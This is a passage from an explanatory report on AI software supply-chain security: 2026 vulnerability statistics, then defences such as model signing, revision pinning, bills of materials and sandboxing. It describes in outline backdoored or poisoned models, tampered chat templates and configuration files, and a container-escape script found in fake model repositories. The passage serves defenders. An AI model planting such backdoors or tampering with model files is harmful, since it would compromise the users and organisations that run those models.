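TrendAI's definition also includes hardware. Adding the same 909 hardware CVEs as in 2025 gives about 3,800, which is already above the forecast range. The two definitions don't match exactly, but the other assumptions are cautious because they assume no growth after June, so the count has probably exceeded TrendAI's forecast. It is much harder to say whether the count has also reached 5% of all CVEs, because the total has grown so quickly.

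Forecasts of the whole catalogue did no better. In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) predicted a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. The same method had missed the 2025 total by only 7.48%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). In May, Gamblin fitted a new model to the data up to April and projected 65,632. In September, CISA reported a projection of 96,000, according to Greig's *Google* (2026).

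| Forecast made in | Predicted total for 2026 | How far the count on 13 November exceeded it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 59,427 | 69% |
| May | 65,632 | 53% |
| September | 96,000 | 4% |

The 2026 total may even end above the upper limit of FIRST's interval, which FIRST gave only a small chance of happening. Starting from VulnCheck's figure, that would take another 17,451 CVEs in the last 48 days of the year, or about 364 a day. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, shows 57,883 CVEs for the first eight months. Comparing this with CVE.ICU's mid-November count gives about 530 a day since the end of August, so the total will pass the limit unless publication slows sharply.

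The median of FIRST's February forecast was 59,427 publications for the year. A third of that is 19,809, and the actual number for January to April was 20,293, only 2% higher. Nearly all of the forecast's error comes from after April. Gamblin thought that the forecast had already failed by spring, with publications running 46% above it, but that comparison uses a baseline of 43,757 for the year instead of the published median.

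### More numbers for old flaws

The number of CVEs can rise because software contains more flaws, people find more of them, or CNAs assign numbers to flaws that previously had none. The last cause was very important in early 2026.

GitHub, the code-sharing site, is also a CNA. It published 785 CVEs from January to April 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026. Gamblin explains that GitHub had expanded its team and was assigning CVE numbers to old advisories that had only GitHub's own identifiers. VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to flaws that no other CNA has claimed, went from 26 CVEs to 837. Together, the two published 4,339 more CVEs than in the same months of 2025, many of them for flaws that were already public.

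Other CNAs published fewer CVEs. Output fell by 1,391 at Patchstack, which covers plugins for the website software WordPress, and by 530 at MITRE. By Gamblin's own figures, the two growing organisations account for 4,339 of the 6,420 CVEs above his baseline, or about two-thirds, so his conclusion that they "almost entirely" explain the gap is too strong.

This explanation is much weaker for the rest of the year. Gamblin counted 5,660 CVEs in April, and Google's researchers counted 10,740 vulnerability disclosures in August. Their methods weren't identical, but the August count is about 5,000 higher. GitHub had been publishing about 1,080 a month, so it would have had to publish nearly six times as many to account for the difference.

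### How much of the growth comes from AI

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, whom Cornelißen quotes, believes searching for flaws with AI drives "a majority of what we're seeing". Kaspersky also names AI tools as the main cause of the rise. These are informed judgements, but nobody has directly measured how much of the rise is due to AI.

Far fewer CVEs are credited to AI. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* identified 1,061 CVEs discovered using AI tools. That is about 3% of the roughly 35,000 CVEs added to the catalogue in that half-year. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, or around 0.5% of the year's total.

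Finders don't have to mention using AI, so 3% is a minimum. It also covers only the first half of the year, before most of the surge. AI is the most likely main cause of the growth since spring, given the timing and the lack of any other known change large enough to explain it. Still, 3% is far from a majority, and an estimate between the two would fit the evidence just as well.

The annual total of CVEs rose by 144% between 2020 and 2025, according to TrendAI. Most of that rise came before AI tools were finding many flaws, so they don't explain the longer trend. The total grew because there is more software and more organisations can now issue CVEs.

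New software particularly affects the AI-related count. Between 2024 and 2025, CVEs in language model tools and applications rose from 419 to 756, and those in AI agents from 74 to 263. CVEs in hardware, the largest category, grew by only 21.6%. Kaspersky argues that developers of AI tools have focused on adding features rather than on security. It adds that AI now writes more of the world's code, of widely varying quality, so AI can introduce flaws as well as find them.

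### Whether more reports mean more danger

Twice as many reported vulnerabilities would mean twice as much danger if software now contained twice as many flaws, attackers exploited the same share of them as before, and users installed fixes no faster. The evidence for each of these conditions is weak or mixed.

Many of the new reports describe old flaws. One bug had put Firefox users at risk for ten years, and fixing it makes them safer. But publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, and the fix protects only people who install it. Google's researchers think that attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program, work out what the developers fixed and attack anyone who hasn't updated. In one case Greig describes, an AI agent found a flaw in remote-access software from BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five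 more groups were doing so within a week.

The number of critical vulnerabilities has grown more slowly than the total. CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026) reports Kaspersky's figures for July to September, when the total was 2.9 times as high as a year earlier and the number of critical vulnerabilities was 2.5 times as high, at about 5,000.

Attackers exploit a small share of published flaws. VulnCheck found first evidence of exploitation for 495 CVEs in the first half of 2026. This was 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. According to The Next Web, the number of exploited flaws grew by 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs grew by 45%.

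The falling percentage is less reassuring than it seems. When GitHub assigns numbers to thousands of old advisories, the share of CVEs that attackers exploit goes down, but nobody is any safer. Zero Day Clock refuses to divide one count by the other for this reason. The number of exploited flaws is a better guide to danger, and three separate sources show it rising:

| Source of the count | Earlier period | Later period | Change in monthly rate |
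|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, as Cisco Talos reports | 186 in 2024 | 241 in 2025 | +30% |
| VulnCheck | About 450 from July to December 2025 | 495 from January to June 2026 | +10% |
| Google | 127 in 2025 | 141 from January to August 2026 | +67% |

*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts Google's increase at almost 100%, perhaps because it compares the same months of each year. Google's total is much smaller than VulnCheck's, so the two evidently use different standards of evidence or cover different products.

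Exploitation may also have sped up since VulnCheck's report. By mid-November the company listed 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026. If that figure and the earlier 495 count the same thing, it added 868 in four and a half months, compared with 495 in the previous six. The exploited share of all flaws stayed at about 1.4% because the total also grew sharply. Part of the increase could come from late discoveries of old attacks, since such catalogues record when a flaw was listed, not when the attacks began. Even so, the claim that exploitation has not risen with discovery has much less support now than it had in July.

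### Are AI-discovered flaws worse?

VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of the 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 2.2%. Many of these flaws were new when VulnCheck counted them, and attackers may exploit some of them later.

Google's findings seem to point the other way. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the AI-discovered vulnerabilities Google examined can lead to remote code execution. Both results can be correct, because Google describes what an attacker could do with a flaw, while VulnCheck counts what attackers have done. A flaw that would give an attacker full control may go unexploited because few people use the program or because users installed the fix in time.

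### How quickly attacks begin

The clearest reason for concern is how quickly attackers exploit flaws. Among exploited flaws, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) also reports that attackers exploited about 23% of these flaws on or before the day of disclosure, and about 200 within a month. Users could not have installed a fix in time for many of them.

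The security company Rapid7 reports much shorter times. In its data for July to September 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The times may be shorter because Rapid7 looks mainly at attacks on recent flaws. Old flaws raise the median time from disclosure to exploitation a great deal, and 94 of the 241 flaws that CISA added to its catalogue in 2025 had CVE numbers from 2024 or earlier. Rapid7 found signs of AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*), but an attacker who used AI to prepare an attack might leave no sign of it.

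The number of registered vulnerabilities reached a record between April and June 2026, but the number of Windows users whose Kaspersky software detected an exploit fell to its lowest level in 18 months. The flaws that Kaspersky most often saw attackers try to use on Windows included three in Microsoft Office from 2017 and 2018. These figures cover only Kaspersky's customers and are weak evidence about attacks on servers that run AI models.

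There is much less evidence about AI software. Kaspersky found that a well-organised hacking group had used a Langflow vulnerability, and calls this one of the first times such a group had exploited AI technology. Isolated cases like this can show that the danger is real, but not how fast it is growing.

### More work for the people who fix flaws

Having many vulnerability reports can do harm even if attackers ignore most of the flaws, because somebody has to read each report. Gamblin argues that the extra work is small. He predicted that GitHub would publish 7,773 CVEs from May to December, and that only 47 of them would be "actionable", meaning that they are in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws or that EPSS, a system that predicts exploitation, gives them a score above 10%.

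That reasoning helps a company decide what to install first, but it doesn't help a program's developers, who have to investigate a report before they know whether it matters. For this reason, the volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have accepted private reports only for high and critical flaws since 26 October 2026. They handle the rest in public, where more people can help. Over 90% of the reports they received in recent years were below the high level.

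### The cut in National Vulnerability Database analysis

The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which republishes every CVE. Its staff used to try to analyse each one, adding a severity score and a list of affected products. Many security tools depend on this information to match CVEs with the software a company has installed.

In 2025 the staff analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that had built up since early 2024. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would give priority to some CVEs and not schedule the rest for analysis. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists the three groups that qualify:

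- flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which NIST aims to analyse within one business day
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in software that a 2021 presidential order on cybersecurity, Executive Order 14028, classes as critical

NIST also moved backlogged CVEs from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular CVE.

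NIST still lists every CVE, so the change leaves the total the same but limits what people can learn from the entries. A flaw in a small library for loading models may not qualify, and a tool that relies on NIST's product lists might then never warn the library's users. The loss is smaller for people whose tools use OSV or GitHub's advisories, which match flaws to package versions themselves.

NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. This saves work, but users lose a second opinion, and the CNA is often the maker of the product. If the CNA supplies no score and the flaw isn't a priority, the flaw may have no score. This could easily happen to a new flaw like the one in scikit-learn's pickle loader.

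As a result, statistics on severe flaws will be harder to compare. TrendAI collected its data on 28 January 2026, before the change, and 46% of its AI-related CVEs already had no score. If that proportion grows, the number of AI flaws rated high or critical could fall in 2026 even if the software does not improve.

The decision was hard to avoid because, at its record 2025 pace, NIST would have analysed only about 42% of the first 100,000 CVEs of 2026.

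### Forecasts beyond 2026

TrendAI's forecast ends with 2026. FIRST's February forecast gave medians of 51,018 CVEs for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028, with an upper limit of nearly 193,000 by 2028. The median for 2027 is 14% below the one for 2026, although Infosecurity Magazine describes the forecast as continued growth. Both medians are now out of date, and the annual count would have to fall by half for 2027 to match its median.

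There are two reasons to expect growth to level off at some point. Gamblin expects GitHub's increase to flatten once it has numbered its old advisories. The supply of old flaws is also limited. Suppose a program contains 1,000 old flaws, its developers add 100 new ones a year, and an AI tool finds half of the flaws present each year. The tool would find 550 flaws in the first year, 325 in the second and about 212 in the third. Eventually it would find about 100 a year, matching the number added.

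Two things could prevent this. Developers who use AI to write three times as much code might add 300 flaws a year instead of 100, and reports would settle at 300 a year. A better tool could also find flaws that the previous one missed, which would start the process again. NIST does not expect the growth in submissions to let up soon, Google's researchers expect AI-assisted discovery to keep increasing in the short to medium term, and Kaspersky considers further growth inevitable.

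The number of reported vulnerabilities seems more likely to stay high in 2027 than to return to its 2025 level, because AI tools are still improving and much old code has yet to be searched. A precise forecast would not be very reliable, since methods that use historical data, such as FIRST's, can become inaccurate when people change how they find flaws.

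## Signing, inventories and isolation

Scanners miss some malicious files, no test finds every backdoor, and new flaws become public faster than many users install the fixes. Anyone who runs downloaded models therefore needs precautions that work even when nobody knows what is wrong with a particular file. Four questions help to sort them:

- Who published this model?
- Have its files changed since then?
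- What other software and models does it depend on?
- What could it reach if it turned out to be hostile?

A digital signature identifies the publisher and reveals changes, while pinning keeps a user on one exact version. A bill of materials lists the dependencies. Isolation restricts what hostile code can reach.

### How model signing works

Signing relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

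The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard signature format for models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. If the gardening group used it for its chat model, the process would be:

1. The group's signing program calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the configuration, tokenizer and chat template.
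2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list.
3. It signs the list with a private key that only the group has, and saves the list and signature in a separate file.
4. A user downloads everything and checks the signature with the matching public key.
5. The user's program hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list.
6. If everything matches, the user loads the model.

Signing the whole list protects the small files as well as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who leaves the weights alone and republishes them with altered configuration or wrapper code. With OMS, an altered file would no longer match its hash in the signed list. The checking program also has to handle files that aren't on the list. In one of the Diffusers attacks, the attacker only had to add a file named None.py, which would leave every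 signed file unchanged.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends checking files straight after download and, ideally, again just before loading, since someone could alter them in between.

Most of the cost comes from hashing. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) split large files into chunks of 1 GB so that a computer can hash several at once:

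File hash = H(H(chunk 1), H(chunk 2), …, H(last chunk))

On a powerful server, hashing and signing a 14 GB model took 1.4 seconds. The 2,276 GB repository for Llama 3.1 405B took about 32 minutes, because the files did not fit in memory and the disk became the bottleneck. Signing added about half a second to the hashing time, and checking the signature added about 6 milliseconds.

A server can avoid nearly all of this delay by hashing the files as they arrive. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that this added less than 0.1% to the download time of a 140 GB model. Hashing it afterwards increased the time from 37 to 57 minutes.

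### Connecting a signature to a publisher

A signature is useful only if the user knows whose it should be. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own account, and a program that accepts any valid signature would have approved it. The user has to set the program to accept only OpenAI's signature.

Publishers can also lose their private keys or have them stolen. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by giving the publisher a new key for each signature. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google, and receives a certificate that links the account to the key for about 10 minutes. After signing, the publisher can throw the key away. Sigstore records the signature in a public log whose entries nobody can delete. If a thief used the gardening group's account, the group could find the unexpected signature in the log, though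 possibly only after some users had downloaded the model.

Signing services can have flaws too. In November 2026 Chainguard reported that Sigstore accepted a faulty kind of public key, for which one fixed signature matched every message. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that this flaw, together with Sigstore's handling of timestamps, meant an attacker who stole a single login token could keep producing valid signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day.

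### What a valid signature leaves open

The signing program doesn't check what a model does. Suppose a member of the gardening group trains a backdoor into the chat model before the group signs it. The list then contains the hash of the backdoored weights, so a user who downloads them gets a match. The signature proves only that the group released these weights. The same would happen if everyone in the group were honest but they had trained the model on poisoned text.

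A signature does make it hard for the group to deny that it released the model, and users who learn of the backdoor can stop trusting the group's other models.

An intruder in a project's build system can also produce valid evidence of a package's origin. PyPI accepts attestations, which are signed statements about where a package came from. According to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), the first malicious Ultralytics releases in 2024 had valid attestations because they came from the project's own release process. The later releases, which the attackers uploaded with a stolen credential, had no attestations, and this difference helped investigators tell the two groups apart.

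An attacker who controls a download server could supply an old version of a model that the publisher signed before fixing a problem. Kliukovkin therefore proposes checking the signer, the model's name and, where possible, its version.

Besides hashes, publishers can sign claims about a model, such as which data they used to train it or how it scored on a test. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends this, but a dishonest publisher can sign a false claim. A mathematical proof that the model was trained correctly would be much stronger evidence, but in 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of no practical way to produce one for large models. They propose a more modest method, in which the trainer publishes a short code calculated from the training data and can later prove whether a particular document was in the data without revealing the rest. This could help if researchers discovered a set of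 poisoned documents.

### When users run a different file

Many people run a GGUF version that a volunteer made from the publisher's model. Rounding the weights produces a new file, so the publisher's signature no longer applies. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that doesn't show that they converted the model honestly.

Someone could check a GGUF file by repeating the conversion that produced it and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to do this. GGUF has no field for details such as which compiler built the conversion program, although these can affect how the weights are rounded.

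They then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. The published details weren't enough to reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format. After the team supplied two missing details, seven of eight rounded files matched exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. Better record-keeping would therefore solve much of the problem, but it would not expose a model built to misbehave after rounding, because a correct conversion would produce the bad behaviour too.

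### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) also reports work to integrate the format into Kaggle, Google's model hub.

An older Hugging Face option lets publishers sign repository changes with a personal key. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which fewer than 2% of the hub's models used this option. Those studies predate OMS, which is easier to use because publishers don't have to manage a key.

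The software that loads a model usually doesn't check its signature, so far fewer people benefit from signing than these efforts might suggest. In July 2026, Kliukovkin described checking signatures at download as still a manual task. Kubernetes clusters can check a program's signature before starting it, but they often download the model after that check. Kliukovkin has proposed an automatic check for KServe, a popular program for running models on Kubernetes. It would refuse to start models with missing signatures as well as wrong ones, because an attacker who can replace a model can also delete its signature. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal.

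### Pinning an exact revision

By default, a loader fetches the newest version of a model. Each change on Hugging Face has a 40-character identifier, and a user can pin the model by giving the loader one of these:

```python
AutoModel.from_pretrained("garden/chat", revision="4f2a91c...")
```

A user who pins a model to a fixed revision keeps getting the same files even if the publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's account, changes the repository. Pinning would have protected people who downloaded a Mir2k model before the attacker activated its chat template. It should also defeat the Diffusers attack that changes the configuration between two requests, because both requests would refer to the same revision. A branch name such as "main" doesn't give this protection because it always points to the latest version.

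Pinning does not protect against files that were already malicious when the user chose the revision. It may also cover only part of the model. The configuration can name code in a second repository, which must be pinned separately, and some ways of loading a model in Transformers fetched the newest code even when the user had pinned the model. The user also relies on the hub to send the right files, unless they record the files' hashes and check them after each download.

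People can pin packages in the same way, which protected projects that required an exact earlier version of LiteLLM. But a pinned package doesn't receive security fixes, so somebody has to review the pins whenever a flaw becomes public.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is what the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* calls a "nested inventory" of the parts of a program. An SBOM for AI also lists models. A shortened one for the gardening group's chat service, in a format called CycloneDX, might contain:

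```json
"components": [
  {"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "garden-chat",
   "version": "1.2",
   "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7d1a..."}]},
  {"type": "library", "name": "transformers", "version": "5.2.0"}
]
```

When Hugging Face disclosed the kernel flaw in Transformers, a company with an inventory like this for every server could have searched for servers running versions before 5.3.0, then checked which of them also had the kernels package. Without inventories, it would have had to inspect each machine. If a widely used model turned out to contain a backdoor, the company could search its inventories for that model's hash.

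A search of an inventory finds only the components that someone has listed, so it could miss the copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV or the copied code behind ShadowMQ. Records for models may be even less complete. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research finding that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

Software can also use an inventory to enforce rules. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a cluster that read a model's inventory before starting the model and blocked it because of its licence, even though its signature was valid.

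Official guidance is most specific on inventories. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum list of what a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI should contain beyond the usual SBOM contents. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), issued in July with agencies from several countries, replaced the general US list from 2021. The G7 guidance is voluntary, but following it could help companies meet some obligations under the EU's AI Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says it expects the AI list to change as the technology develops.

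### Isolation

Isolation assumes that the other precautions have failed. A cautious user could load a stranger's model like this:

1. Download a pinned revision without loading it, and check the hashes.
2. Copy the files into a sandbox that contains no passwords, access keys or private documents.
3. Block all connections from the sandbox to the internet and to the rest of the company's network.
4. Load the model there and exchange only questions and answers with it.
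5. Delete the sandbox afterwards.

Malicious code could still run in the sandbox, but it would have little to steal and no way to send it out. A reverse shell couldn't connect to the attacker, and the script in the fake Privacy Filter couldn't have fetched its first command. A user can also convert a pickle model to safetensors inside the sandbox and copy out only the new file.

The sandbox can be a container or a virtual machine. Containers use fewer resources, but they share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there may let a program escape. One version of the fake Qwen2 repositories included a script for breaking out of containers. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and is usually harder to escape. Chainguard tests software in small virtual machines that have no outgoing network access or credentials, and starts a fresh one to confirm each flaw it finds.

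Sandboxing is more complicated for models that need a graphics processor, because the sandbox must have access to the processor's driver, and hostile code inside could exploit a flaw in the driver. Isolation also takes work to set up, and libraries that fetch extra code while loading will fail until someone supplies the missing files.

Weak boundaries helped the attacker in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The company reports that the intruder used stolen credentials to move into other internal clusters and sent control traffic through ordinary public services. Fewer credentials within reach and tighter limits on outgoing traffic would have made these steps harder. A security executive quoted by Mascellino recommends the same "unglamorous" measures, along with dividing networks into separate parts.

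Blocking all traffic is impractical for an agent that has to browse websites or send email. Its owner can limit it to certain addresses, but malware may use one of them, as the ARTEX agent's malware did with Hugging Face. A company can have one machine download models and pass them to the others, so that it can block the others' access to Hugging Face. Agents also need credentials for their work, so each should have its own, with as few permissions as possible.

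Isolation can't make a model's output safe. If a backdoored model writes code with a security flaw, the code leaves the sandbox as ordinary output, and the harm occurs wherever someone runs it.

In the table below, "prevents" means the control stops the attack before it does harm, "detects" means it reveals the problem, and "limits" means it reduces the damage.

| Attack | Signature check | Pinning | Bill of materials | Isolation |
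|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake copy of a well-known model | Prevents, if the user requires the real publisher's signature | No effect | No effect | Limits |
| Model files replaced after release | Prevents, unless the attacker can also sign as the publisher | Prevents, for users who pinned an earlier revision | Detects, if it records hashes | Limits |
| Chat template altered by a volunteer who converts the model | Prevents only if the user insists on a file the original publisher signed | Prevents later changes only | No effect | Limits what an agent can do |
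| Backdoor planted before signing | No effect | No effect | Limits, by locating copies once the backdoor is known | Limits actions, but not wrong answers |
| Accidental flaw in a library | No effect | No effect, and may delay the fix | Detects, once the flaw is public | Limits |
| Poisoned package release | Detects some releases made outside the project's build system | Prevents, if the pinned version is clean | Detects, once the poisoning is public | Limits |
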